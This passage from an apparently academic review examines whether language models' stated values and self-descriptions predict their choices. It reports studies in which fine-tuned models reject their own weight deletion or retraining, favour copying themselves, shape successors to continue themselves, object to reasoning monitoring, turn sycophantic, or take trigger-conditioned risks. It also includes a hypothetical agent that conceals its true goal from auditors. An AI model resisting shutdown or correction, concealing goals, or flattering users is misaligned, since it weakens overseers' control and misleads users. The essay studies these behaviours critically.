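Three more measures compare the values in the reasoning with those in the answer. Survival is the share of values in the reasoning that also appear in the answer, and suppression is the share that don't. Emergence is the share of values absent from the reasoning that appear in the answer.

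On a sample of 500 scenarios, reasoning before answering lowered GPT-4o's alignment rate from 0.45 to 0.42, Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.48 to 0.43 and Qwen3 8B's from 0.44 to 0.40. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.48 to 0.50. All four changes were statistically significant but small. Random labels would score about 0.30. Over the full set of scenarios, reasoning increased the distance between GPT-4o's answers and its stated values from 0.169 to 0.179. In a typical scenario, its immediate answer was about 3.4 steps from its stated values, out of a possible 20, and its reasoned answer was about 3.6 steps away.

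Rakshit and colleagues use "pseudo-deliberation" for reasoning that looks principled but doesn't bring the answer closer to the model's values. Their main evidence is that GPT-4o often mentioned achievement, power and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its answer, while security and universalism more often appeared in both. They suggest that training for socially acceptable answers filters out the more self-interested values. But leaving a value out doesn't by itself show a failure to act on it, because good deliberation can have the same result. Someone deciding whether to report a friend's mistake might consider the effect on their own career, reject that as a reason and never mention it.

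The scoring also counts leaving out a value as a departure. If a model rates five values as ones to encourage and its short answer discusses two, the other three count against it, although the answer contradicts none of them. The third task gives the model definitions of the values but not its ratings from the first task. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning alone doesn't make the answer match ratings given elsewhere. It doesn't test whether models would do better if they reasoned about their own stated values.

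We also can't learn much from these results about models trained to reason at length. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B are older models that wrote out their steps because they were prompted to.

### Correcting the answer or the reasoning

Rakshit and colleagues also built an auditing system, VIVALDI, which checks a draft against the model's stated values. One component identifies the values in the draft, another lists those that are missing, excessive or contradictory, a third plans the repairs, and a fourth rewrites the text. The system can audit the answer, the reasoning, or the reasoning first and then the answer if the answer still falls short. The table shows results for GPT-4o on 500 scenarios. The human figures are the percentage of comparisons, excluding ties, in which raters thought the audited answer fitted the stated values better than the original.

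| Version | Alignment rate | Distance | Preferred by raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 0.451 | 0.168 | |
| Immediate answer, rewritten once | 0.539 | 0.124 | 68.0% |
| Immediate answer, rewritten up to twice | 0.577 | 0.108 | 65.2% |
| Reasoned answer | 0.432 | 0.175 | |
| Reasoning corrected once | 0.431 | 0.172 | 56.7% |
| Reasoning corrected up to twice | 0.444 | 0.166 | 60.0% |
| Reasoning corrected once, then answer if needed | 0.533 | 0.143 | 72.4% |

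Rewriting the final answer clearly improved the score, while correcting only the reasoning hardly changed it. But the system keeps a rewritten answer only if it scores at least as well as the previous one, and the researchers used the same method of identifying values for the final results. Selecting answers by a score will raise that score, whether or not it improves anything else. Correcting the reasoning affects the score less directly, because the model still has to write a new answer.

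The human comparison is therefore better evidence. Raters who didn't know which answer was which preferred the rewritten ones about two-thirds of the time. The advantage of rewriting over correcting the reasoning is less certain, because each percentage comes from at most 60 scenarios, giving a standard error of at least 6 points, and raters compared each version only with its own original. A second rewrite raised the automatic score but not the raters' preference, which may be an early sign of optimizing for the automatic score.

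The raters judged which answer better matched a list of values, but were not asked which gave better advice. An audited answer may mention security and tradition because the list requires it, even if a shorter reply would serve the user better.

### Does advice count as action?

Rakshit and colleagues argue that language models act through dialogue, so their values take effect in the advice they give. This is partly right, because a person may end a marriage or leave a job on a model's advice, and advice isn't a description of the model. Advice is closer to action than a self-rating is, but not as close as a tool call.

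VALDI measures something closer to statements than to actions, because it scores the values an answer expresses rather than the action it recommends. Two answers could both recommend turning down a promotion but get different scores because one cites family and the other freedom. An answer could also praise honesty at length and then suggest saying nothing. Scoring the recommendation would be a better test of whether stated values guide advice.

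ValueActionLens has a similar weakness. Its actions are first-person descriptions of behavior, and choosing between two of them is close to answering a second questionnaire.

The format of a task can change which values a model seems to have. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) presents the same value conflicts as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out in working software environments. In a comparison of four models, the same model's value profiles differed markedly between the two formats. A model whose advice matches its stated values may therefore still depart from them when it uses tools.

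## Training that moves self-description and behaviour together

Unlike a persona instruction, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and in several experiments it changed both how the model described itself and what it chose. Some researchers train a model on choices and then ask it to describe itself, to test whether its self-descriptions change with its behaviour. Others train it on descriptions of itself and then give it choices, to test whether training on descriptions alone can change its behaviour.

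### From choices to self-description

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on choices that all showed the same preference. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) explains that in one set, a model might learn to pick a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller, certain sum. The examples didn't label either option as risky or describe the model, but after training the models called themselves risk-seeking.

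Bozoukov and colleagues repeated this with Gemma 2 9B. They asked the trained model whether it preferred risk or safety, had it rate its appetite for risk from 0 to 100, and asked how it thought its training had changed its choices between lotteries. All the answers fitted the training. The match was weaker for more complicated habits. About 85% of answers were right for a model trained to write insecure code, and between 56% and 72% for models trained to trick a user into saying a secret word.

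Describing oneself as risk-seeking takes one word, and the questions practically offer a choice of two. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, set a much harder test. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the character took the option with the higher score:

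score = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*o*ᵢ

Here *o*ᵢ is the option's value on attribute *i*, and *w*ᵢ is a weight that the researchers drew at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, but did not include these weights in the training data.

The researchers then had the models make new choices for the characters and used regression to estimate the weights behind them. The estimated weights correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended weights, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they were weighing each attribute, and these reports correlated 0.54 (GPT-4o) and 0.50 (GPT-4o mini) with the weights estimated from their choices. Reports from the same models before training correlated only 0.10 and −0.01 with those weights, so general knowledge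 of what people want in a condo can't explain the match.

Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest figure they cite for people is about 0.80. For reports of weights for 100 new characters that had no part in the training on choices, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The starting figures for these new characters are less impressive because their weights weren't random. A model that associates Jean Valjean with poverty could use that stereotype both to choose the cheaper cereal for him and to report that price matters.

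In all of these reports, the model describes how it plays a character, which isn't quite the same as describing itself. But the reports are much more accurate than most of the forecasts and trait ratings in earlier experiments, probably because the question specifies the exact decision and training made the tendency strong.

#### Accurate reports without introspection

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on choices may instead have taught them, as a side effect, to give matching reports. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the internal state it describes, and the model must not have inferred it from its own earlier output. The model must also have represented that it is in that state, rather than just turning the state directly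 into words.

The last condition is the hardest to establish. In Lindsey's example, someone stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love" and then asks what it is thinking about. It answers "love", but it may not have recognised anything about itself. A model trained on gambles might answer "risk" in the same way.

An accurate self-report is useful for predicting a model's behaviour whether or not it comes from introspection. But its source matters if the behaviour changes again, because a model that has only learned to say "risk" might keep saying it. For instance, after Blandfort and Pawar tuned a model on a record of its own behaviour, its self-reports partly described how it had behaved before the tuning.

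In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B to take risks when a trigger appeared in the prompt and to play safe otherwise. The model learned this almost perfectly, but it did worse than the untrained model on questions about the trigger. Betley and colleagues had better results with the same kind of task, so this failure isn't inevitable, but it shows that training can change a model's choices without giving it an accurate description of them.

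### From self-description to choices

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, worked in the other direction. They trained five open models on answers to questions about what the model is. They used five self-conceptions, each of which gives the word "I" a different meaning:

- the model's weights
- the process that is running now, with its current context
- the model family, including earlier and later versions
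- the model's goal
- the model's preferences

The training data for each self-conception consisted of 1,200 short dialogues. The answers in them cover what the model is, what else would count as the same individual, which changes it would survive and when it would end. Another model checked that no dialogue stated or implied a preference, an intention or a value judgement, or claimed consciousness. Training each of the five models separately on each of the five self-conceptions produced 25 versions.

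The researchers then told each version that it was working in a production service and that a proposed change needed its approval. The change would replace the model's weights, restart its process, retire its model family, or give it a new goal or new preferences. The scenarios were meant to leave the model no practical reason to object. In each scenario, the model approved or declined the change 64 times, giving a short reason each time.

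Hao and Ho report that every self-conception made models 8 to 52 percentage points more likely than the untrained models to reject the change that would end what they identified with. The other columns of this table are averages of the rates Hao and Ho give for each model.

| "I" refers to | Reported rise (points) | Untrained models reject | Versions with this self-conception reject | Versions with the other four reject |
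|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 45 | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| Running process | 52 | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Model family | 27 | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Goal | 8 | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Preferences | 24 | 97% | 91% | 67% |

The reported rises don't fit a comparison with the untrained models. Those models already rejected new preferences 97% of the time, so the rate could not have risen by 24 points. The reported figures are much closer to the gap between the last two columns, which is the difference between each self-conception and the other four.

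After training, average rejection rose by about 18 points for weights, 32 for the running process and 43 for the family. It didn't change for goals and fell by 6 points for preferences. These averages are uncertain because gpt-oss, one of the five models, declined to answer most of the questions before training. Its untrained rate for replacing the weights comes from nine answers. Without gpt-oss, average rejection rises by about 16 points for goals and stays level for preferences.

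The comparison between trained versions is in some ways better, because they all had the same amount of training and differ only in the self-description they were trained on. It supports the main conclusion that the content of a self-description can affect a choice that never appeared in the training.

Training did not make the models more protective in general. Of the 20 average rejection rates for changes to something the model did not identify with, 14 fell. Versions that identified with their family became especially compliant, rejecting only 5% of proposals to replace their weights. Versions that identified with their running process were much less selective. They rejected 85% of new goals and 90% of new preferences, and their resistance to retiring the model family rose as much as their resistance to a restart.

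#### A model that identifies with its weights

In one self-conception, the model is its weights, wherever they run, and it ends when no copy of them exists. After this training, three of the four models were more likely to reject a proposal to replace their weights and delete every copy of the old ones. The rejection rate rose from 47% to 87% in Muse, from 62% to 86% in DeepSeek and from 38% to 67% in Gemma, but fell from 64% to 56% in Qwen.

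Another scenario involved a proposal to shut down the model's deployment and delete its weights, while an identical deployment elsewhere would take over. The versions that identified with their weights approved this 74% of the time, but only 18% of the time when the replacement came from an unrelated model series. The untrained models had no such preference, with approval rates of 47% and 58%.

This is good evidence that the models did more than react to a familiar phrase. Both proposals mention deleting the model's weights, but only the second would leave no copy. But the identical deployment also had the same goal, preferences and memories, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. A replacement that shared only the weights would be a better test.

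In a third scenario, the model had to choose what to carry over to a second deployment while the original kept running. These versions put the exact weights first about 90% of the time, compared with 5% for the untrained models. The choice could reflect a preference for more copies of itself, but it could also result from training on 1,200 dialogues that discussed its weights.

#### Copies and successors

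Hao and Ho regard the results on copying as the most important for safety. The untrained models approved an unnecessary copy of themselves 15% of the time. The versions that identified with something that can exist in several places, which was every identity except the running process, approved it 42% to 53% of the time. Their approval of copying an unrelated deployment also rose, from 0% to between 16% and 29%, so part of the change was a general tolerance for copying. These figures are averages, and Gemma changed in the opposite direction, approving a copy of itself 69% of the time before training and no more than 12% afterwards.

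The researchers also asked models to configure a more capable successor. The untrained models almost always had the successor take instructions from the operator. The versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences trained the successor to see itself as their continuation in 43% to 48% of answers. Hao and Ho describe this as going against the operator's instruction, but the scenario leaves the configuration to the model, so the choice is worrying but not disobedient.

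In a related test, models mostly kept the thing they identified with in the successor and seldom taught it to identify with something different. Hao and Ho conclude that the models wanted to continue themselves, not just spread a belief. But the untrained models made similar choices, and three of the trained models made almost the same choices for the successor of an unrelated deployment. A general preference for continuity would explain much of this.

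#### A choice on paper

In all of these scenarios, the model chooses between written options, without tools, access to its own weights or a real operator. Hao and Ho say they measured stated preferences and did not test whether these carry over to behaviour elsewhere.

An obvious next test is to give a model a real task that includes deleting the old weights. A model that declines to approve the deletion when asked might still run the command partway through a long job. It might also object in its written reply while deleting the files, much as models in *Mind the GAP* refused in words but complied through tools. A model that approved the deletion and then secretly kept a copy would be more dangerous than anything in these results.

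Asking for approval may also encourage the model to protect itself, since it implies that the model's own interests are relevant. Each version comes from a single training run, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

### Claims of consciousness

In *The Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on text in which the models claim to be conscious. Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) report in *When AI Says It Feels* that the trained models also expressed preferences that were not in the training text. These included objections to people monitoring their reasoning, sadness about being shut down, a desire for lasting memory and more autonomy, and claims to moral consideration. The change was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek V3.1.

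On practical tasks, however, the models remained "cooperative and helpful", so the training changed a wide range of stated preferences without obviously changing how the models worked. Whether this is another one-sided effect depends on the tasks, since a person who resents surveillance can still do good work under it. Only a task in which helping conflicts with the stated preference, such as setting up a tool that monitors the model's own reasoning, can show whether the preference affects behaviour.

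"Cooperative" can also cover several different behaviours, some of which Ishikawa and colleagues measured separately. They rewarded five small models for expressing feelings, intentions and self-awareness, and compared them with models rewarded for the opposite. The models that expressed feelings were less sycophantic on questions designed to elicit sycophancy, but answered less truthfully on a test of common misconceptions. Both groups had been trained, so the differences could come from either group's training. Still, training on self-expression affected answers on other subjects.

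### Warmth that lowers accuracy

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to give warmer replies, then tested them on questions where mistakes matter. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals', and the increase was largest when users expressed vulnerability. In a summary of the study, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) add that the warm models were 40% more likely, in relative terms, to validate a user's false belief.

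The Oxford Internet Institute's page on the study (2026) gives as an example the claim that coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models identify this as a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response" and then discuss how it could help.

Tone is part of self-presentation, so here a change in self-presentation came with a change in behaviour. We would expect the same change from an agreeable person who dislikes contradicting people. In *The Personality Illusion*, by contrast, telling models to be agreeable hardly affected how often they gave way. The two results don't compare training with prompting directly, because *The Personality Illusion* tested verdicts on moral dilemmas, while the result for warm models mostly concerns facts. A warm model also has a more obvious reason to soften its answer when a user has a false belief about a heart attack than when it is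 judging a moral dilemma.

The training data may also be a cause. If warm replies in the training set mostly go to pleasant users who are right, a model could learn that warmth and agreement belong together. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) examined this explanation for a related problem, that warmth training makes models easier to talk into harmful replies. They rewrote the user turns in the training dialogues to be disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies. They report that this helped in the four models they tested. If so, a model can be trained to be warm without becoming more compliant, and the effect of a trained trait on behaviour depends on the examples used to teach it.

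### A trained character and a prompted one

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, compared training and prompting on the same models. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B each of 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving, sycophantic and malicious ones. The training had three stages:

1. The researchers wrote about ten first-person statements for each persona, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
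2. A larger model answered questions in character, with the statements in its prompt. The smaller model learned to prefer these answers to its own ordinary ones, without seeing the statements.
3. The smaller model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and then trained on all of this text.

To test how firmly the models held their personas, the researchers asked them 500 ordinary questions with an added instruction to stop acting, such as to ignore any role-play and answer as their real selves. A classifier then guessed from each reply which of the 11 personas the model had. System prompts did badly because the models often went back to sounding like ordinary assistants. Steering vectors worked well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Training worked best on average.

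This fits the idea that training changes a model's default behaviour. A model with a sarcastic system prompt has a description of the role it is supposed to drop in its context. A model trained to be sarcastic has no such text, and it stays sarcastic when asked for its natural voice. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean the trained character is deeper in any other sense.

In another test, the untrained model answered a question in its usual way, and the trained model then replied to the user's follow-up, "Tell me more." The classifier's F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. Without the stage in which the models wrote about themselves, the scores were 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.66 for Qwen. Training on self-descriptions thus made the trained manner more stable, even after an earlier reply in a different manner.

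These tests measure how a model talks, and the researchers say their training changes that more than what it says. When a user asked where to buy steroids, several differently trained versions of Llama all declined, each in its own style. A sarcastic model that is hard to talk out of its sarcasm could still make the same bets and tool calls as it did before the training.

The malicious persona affected task performance in some models. Llama's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 67% to 54%, but Qwen's barely changed. The persona's statements call for plausible but misleading advice, and its training examples contained subtly wrong answers, so Llama may simply have learned to give wrong answers from those examples.

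### Why changing the weights may reach behaviour

Part of the explanation comes from experiments on what fine-tuning does inside a model. Researchers often leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them, called an adapter. In its simplest form, an adapter changes a layer's output for an input *x* from *Wx* to

*h* = *Wx* + *c*(*a* · *x*)*b*

where *W* is the layer's original weights, *a* and *b* are lists of numbers that training adjusts, and *c* is a fixed scale. Since *a* · *x* is a single number, the adapter can only add more or less of the same list, *b*. It works much like a steering vector whose strength varies with the input.

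Bozoukov and colleagues found that one such adapter, in a single layer, was enough to make Gemma describe itself as risk-seeking every time. Wang and colleagues found that larger adapters, which could have learned something more complicated, also pushed the activations almost entirely along one line, even when the model was reading an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They then trained a steering vector on the choices between risky and safe options, with no adapter, and the model's self-description changed as well.

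This last result is close to the common cause that Kocielnik and colleagues could not look for in proprietary models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already has an internal representation of risk, which it uses both to make choices and to describe itself, and that training acts on that representation. They call this a "fuzzy hypothesis". One piece of evidence for it is that the vector for safe choices was most closely associated with words such as "cautious" and "lowering", in several languages.

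The match between self-description and behaviour may come from the particular trait rather than from a general ability to know oneself. Bozoukov and colleagues found that the directions for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and using one in place of the other produced the right self-description only 10% to 22% of the time. They scored only what the models said, so their results don't show that these directions also control the models' choices.

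The reasons a persona instruction often fails to do the same are more speculative. In Zhang and colleagues' account, a persona only adjusts the model's default, while training can change the default itself. In the earlier dilemma example, the persona raised the chance of giving way only to 18%. If training had first raised the default to 50%, the same persona would raise it to 67%. It is also possible, though none of these experiments tests it, that a word such as "agreeable" in a prompt activates a representation that mainly affects ratings, while training on replies changes one that affects choices too.

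A less interesting explanation is that training supplies more information than a prompt does, and often more relevant information. Betley and colleagues' models were trained on many risky choices, and the warm models on many warm replies, whereas Han and colleagues' agreeable persona consisted of three adjectives. If so, a prompt with hundreds of examples might also change behaviour.

Hao and Ho's results are the hardest to explain in this way, because their dialogues contain no choices. Perhaps the training supplied only the identity, and the models had already learned from human writing that people usually resist their own end. If so, the sentence "You end when that tensor no longer exists" would be enough to suggest what to do about a proposal to delete the tensor, even though the sentence expresses no preference.

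Changing a model's self-description and behaviour together may not require training. According to Hao and Ho, Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues gave models different identities through system prompts in *The Artificial Self* (2026), and argued that this can change behaviour as much as changing the models' goals. Running Hao and Ho's scenarios with their definitions in a system prompt would show how much of the effect comes from the weights and how much from what the models learned about themselves.

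## Does trait expression imply goal-driven consistency?

Saying that a model trained to identify with its weights wants to keep them is a stronger claim than saying that its self-description matches its choices, because an agent that wants something has a goal that can guide many different actions. *The Personality Illusion* makes a similar distinction when it concludes that changing a model's self-reported traits with a persona doesn't necessarily bring "deeper, goal-driven consistency".

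An agent has goal-driven consistency if its behavior keeps serving the same goal when the wording, the situation and the available means change. Suppose an agent orders paper for an office and always chooses the cheapest supplier. If it stops when the request omits the word "budget", the wording explains its choices better than a goal does. If it buys cheap paper under any wording but books expensive hotels, it only has a habit of buying cheap paper.

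The most informative test is to block the agent's usual way of achieving the supposed goal. If the cheap supplier's website is down, an agent that aims to save money will look for another cheap supplier or wait a day, while an agent that only has a habit of using that website has no alternative. Conversely, if the supplier adds a delivery charge that makes it the most expensive option, an agent that aims to save money should stop using it.

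Beliefs complicate these tests, since an agent that wants to save money will still buy the more expensive paper if it is wrong about the prices. Rowbottom's *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* defends a similar explanation of people who act against what they profess. Someone may sincerely say that death isn't bad and then tremble when it is close, because their confidence in the claim changes with the context. An agent's behavior can therefore change because its beliefs have changed, even if its goal stays the same.

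### Four purchasing agents

A researcher could test four agents that order office supplies by asking each one what it aims for, asking it to book a hotel, and then taking its usual supplier's website offline.

| Agent | Stated aim | Hotel it books | What it does when the website is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | low cost | the cheapest adequate one | finds another cheap supplier |
| Mistaken | high quality | the cheapest adequate one | finds another cheap supplier |
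| Concealing | low cost | one owned by a company called Northgate | orders Northgate paper through a reseller |
| Erratic | low cost | the first on the list | reports an error and stops |

All the agents except the erratic one have goal-driven consistency. The mistaken agent saves money as reliably as the candid one, although it describes itself as caring about quality. The concealing agent is just as consistent, but its goal is to serve Northgate's business.

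Three of the agents give the same self-report, so we can't use it to tell them apart. A behavioural task can also fail if it scores only the stated aim. Suppose each order is a choice between two suppliers, and Northgate is the cheaper one in five orders out of ten. The concealing agent places all ten orders with Northgate, so it picks the cheaper supplier five times, as often as we would expect from tossing a coin. It looks erratic when scored for thrift. A researcher would notice the consistency only by counting orders by company.

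Asking the same question in different contexts can help distinguish a concealed aim from an honest mistake. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, give the example of a chatbot prompted to act as a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer has to mislead each buyer about a different thing, so someone who plays both buyers can expose the deception by comparing the answers. Comparing answers won't expose a lie that suits every listener, such as the concealing agent's claim to keep costs low. But that agent might start buying from the cheapest supplier when it learns that an auditor will check its orders, whereas the mistaken agent has no reason to change.

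### From steady self-descriptions to goals

Some researchers, according to Han and colleagues, see models' trait profiles as meaningful reflections of internalised patterns of behaviour. An argument from such profiles to goals could run as follows:

1. Instruction-tuned models give trait reports that are stable and related to one another.
2. In people, such reports reflect lasting dispositions that guide behaviour.
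3. Models resemble people in this respect.
4. Dispositions of this kind serve goals.
5. Therefore, models have goals that guide what they do.

Han and colleagues tested the third premise of this argument, which they don't make themselves, and their results count against it. Studies of people find a modest link between steady answers and dispositions. The argument depends on the same link holding in models, but the experiments mostly didn't find it.

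Steady reports would be better evidence that a model has goals if only models with goals could produce them. But training that rewards attractive answers can also make reports steady, and so can a tendency to choose answers near one end of the scale. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of models with goals would give steady, interrelated reports, and so would 90% of models without goals. Someone who had put the chance that a model has goals at 50% should raise it to only about 51% after seeing such reports. The increase will be similarly small whenever the two percentages are close.

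Inferring goals from dispositions is doubtful even for people. Neuroticism includes a tendency to worry, but people seldom worry in order to achieve something. Likewise, even if a model's ratings perfectly predicted how often it agreed with users, it might agree only out of habit. The models trained on risky choices described their tendency correctly, but that doesn't show that they take risks to achieve anything. Han and colleagues propose rewarding models for consistent behaviour in tasks such as resisting social pressure. This might make their behaviour steadier, but it could do so by teaching them a habit rather than a goal.

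### From failed prediction to no goals

Having found that self-reports rarely predicted behaviour, Han and colleagues suggest that models, unlike people, "lack intrinsic goals, motivations, or consistent internal states". The inference depends on a premise that they don't state:

1. Models' self-reports don't reliably predict their behaviour.
2. If an agent had goals, it would report them correctly, and its self-reports would predict its behaviour.
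3. Therefore, models have no goals.

The second premise is false for the mistaken and concealing agents, and there are human cases too. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel once met a nineteen-year-old neighbour who owned an expensive new pickup truck and regretted that he couldn't afford a four-year university. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel (2012) imagines that the rest of the neighbour's life followed the same pattern. The neighbour would then value the truck more than the education, even if he never said so. A dog digging for a bone also has a goal, and it can't report anything.

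Personality questionnaires also contain few questions about goals. A model's ratings of how talkative or considerate it is don't show what it is trying to achieve. If its agreeableness score fails to predict whether it changes its verdict on a dilemma, we learn very little about what goals it might have.

When a model's self-reports fail to predict its behavior, that is still some evidence against its having goals, because agents that have goals and can talk often describe those goals correctly. If 60% of models with goals would fail these tests and 90% of models without goals would, a failure should lower the probability that a model has goals from 50% to 40%. That is a larger change than steady reports justified, but it is far from proof that the model lacks goals.

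The word "intrinsic" makes the conclusion harder to assess because it could describe a goal that didn't come from an instruction, or one that the agent values for its own sake. Goal-driven consistency requires neither. For example, an accountant who cuts costs only because an employer wants it can do so consistently and find new ways when the old ones stop working.

Han and colleagues also have a better argument, which doesn't depend on self-reports. They describe models' behaviour as depending more on the prompt and context than on stable traits. A model fails the first part of the definition if irrelevant changes of wording change what it does. But it is hard to show that the changes are irrelevant, since an agent with one steady goal may also act differently in different contexts.

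### A character's goals and a model's goals

Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot's behavior as "role-play all the way down" and would place any goals in the character it is playing. A convincingly played character can appear to have beliefs and desires, but in their view the model that generates the text has none.

In Shanahan and colleagues' account, however, a chatbot doesn't choose one character in advance. It keeps open a range of characters that fit the text so far, and the range narrows as the conversation continues. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object. When the player gives up, the chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well, so it can't have settled on one at the start. They point out that a chatbot could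 avoid this by recording its choice in hidden text. A model that reasons privately before answering can do that.

The same check is useful for goals. If a model seems to be pursuing a goal halfway through a conversation, a researcher can rerun the conversation from that point. If the goal changes between runs, it was only one of several that the text up to that point allowed.

On this account, a model's statements about its own survival are weak evidence that it wants to survive. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Most of the speakers in a model's training text are people, who fear death, and some are fictional machines that attack humans to protect themselves. A model can continue a threatening conversation in the voice of either. As Shanahan and colleagues say, a character with access to email or a bank account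 could still do as much harm as a person facing a real threat. The main difference for predicting its behavior is that the character's goal may disappear when the conversation leads the model to play another character.

Their paper is about base models, and they say it is unclear how later training affects the role-play account. Later training can produce tendencies that outlast a role. The characters that Maiya and colleagues trained kept their manner when told to stop acting, and Zhang and colleagues found a cautious default under many personas that doesn't belong to any one character. Neither tendency is a goal, but both make it harder to argue that a trained model is only the character it is playing.

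### When does conduct show a goal?

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe interpretationism, a position in the philosophy of mind, as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They stress that very simple creatures could qualify and that the view doesn't presuppose consciousness. Saying that a model has a goal in this sense is therefore a fairly modest claim.

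In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein apply interpretationism to recent models, naming Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson as prominent proponents. They cite Robert Stalnaker's definition that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. By this standard, the mistaken purchasing agent wants low prices, whatever it says about quality.

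Coding agents are strong evidence on this view. They break a task into parts, write code, run tests and revise the plan when it fails, which means they look for new means to the same end. Goldstein and Levinstein find this competence hard to dismiss, but they raise three complications:

- The agent's goal comes from the user's prompt.
- Each session starts without any memory of earlier ones.
- Pre-training, later training, the system prompt and the user all shape what the agent does, with no clear order of priority among them.

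The accountant example shows that where a goal comes from makes no difference to goal-driven consistency. Starting each session afresh limits how long a goal can last, but a task that takes many hours gives plenty of time to test one. The mixture of influences is a more serious problem, because an agent that follows whichever influence is strongest may have no single goal.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the greatest threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. One of their two suggested replies is that each conversation may produce a separate agent. An agent that plays chess would want to win and have no interest in poetry, even if the same model wrote a poem the day before. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up on using one conversation to predict another, which is what someone vetting a model wants to do. Goal-driven consistency would still be testable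 within a conversation.

Alternatively, a stable goal such as pleasing the user may produce unstable behaviour, because a model might give different answers to people who want different things. But this explanation is useful only if it rules something out. The goal of pleasing the user can't explain why most of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers about sexism changed when Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the options, since the user's wishes had not changed. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open and suggest measuring how models' strategies in games change with the prompt.

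### Partial fits

Interpretationists can still ask whether a model has a goal and expect a yes or a no. Schwitzgebel's account allows answers in between. He argues that having an attitude mainly means fitting a stereotype, the cluster of tendencies that people regard as characteristic of that attitude. Someone who values their marriage is disposed to say so, but also to spend time working through tensions and to be alarmed if their spouse seems to grow distant. He thinks desires and personality traits have the same structure, and a person can partly fit the stereotype of either.

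His example of a partial fit is Juliet, a philosophy professor who sincerely says that people of all races are equally beautiful, but whose spontaneous reactions favour white people. He says that she "kind of" finds all races equally beautiful, and that once her dispositions are fully described, there is nothing more to report. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, likewise holds that it is not quite right either to ascribe such a belief or to deny it.

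A model with an agreeable persona seems to be a similar case. It rates itself as agreeable, but it gives way to users about as often as it did before it had the persona. To say that it only pretends to be agreeable assumes a hidden truth about its character, but it may just have some agreeable tendencies and lack others. Schwitzgebel would give the model's choices considerable weight, because he objects to accounts that identify people's attitudes with what they endorse. He also holds that someone can largely fit the profile of one attitude while believing that they have the opposite one. If he is right, we should expect some agents to be mistaken about their own attitudes, and the argument from failed prediction loses its second premise.

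Schwitzgebel's account is harder to apply to models than to people. The stereotypes include feelings, and it is uncertain whether models have any. He allows us to leave out parts that don't apply, as we leave out speech when we say what a dog wants. A greater problem is that dispositions concern what happens under normal conditions. Someone who is short with colleagues while ill may still be a kind person, because illness is an excuse. It is unclear whether a system prompt that makes a model selfish is a similar excuse or part of the model's normal conditions.

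Other philosophers think that a complete description of someone's tendencies omits the internal representations that produce them. In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore (2023) replies to Schwitzgebel that in-between cases fall into several categories, and that representations explain each category differently. In a model with an agreeable persona, for example, one representation might affect the ratings and another the choices. Researchers have a better chance of checking this in a model than in Juliet, because they can record every activation.

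### Consistency in if–then patterns

Behavior can also vary in a consistent way. Walter Mischel, whose 1968 book cast doubt on broad traits, later worked with Yuichi Shoda, and they argued that people's consistency often lies in if–then patterns. For example, two children might be equally aggressive on average, but one lashes out when other children tease him and the other when an adult tells him off. Averaging over situations would hide both the difference between the children and the consistent pattern in each child's behavior.

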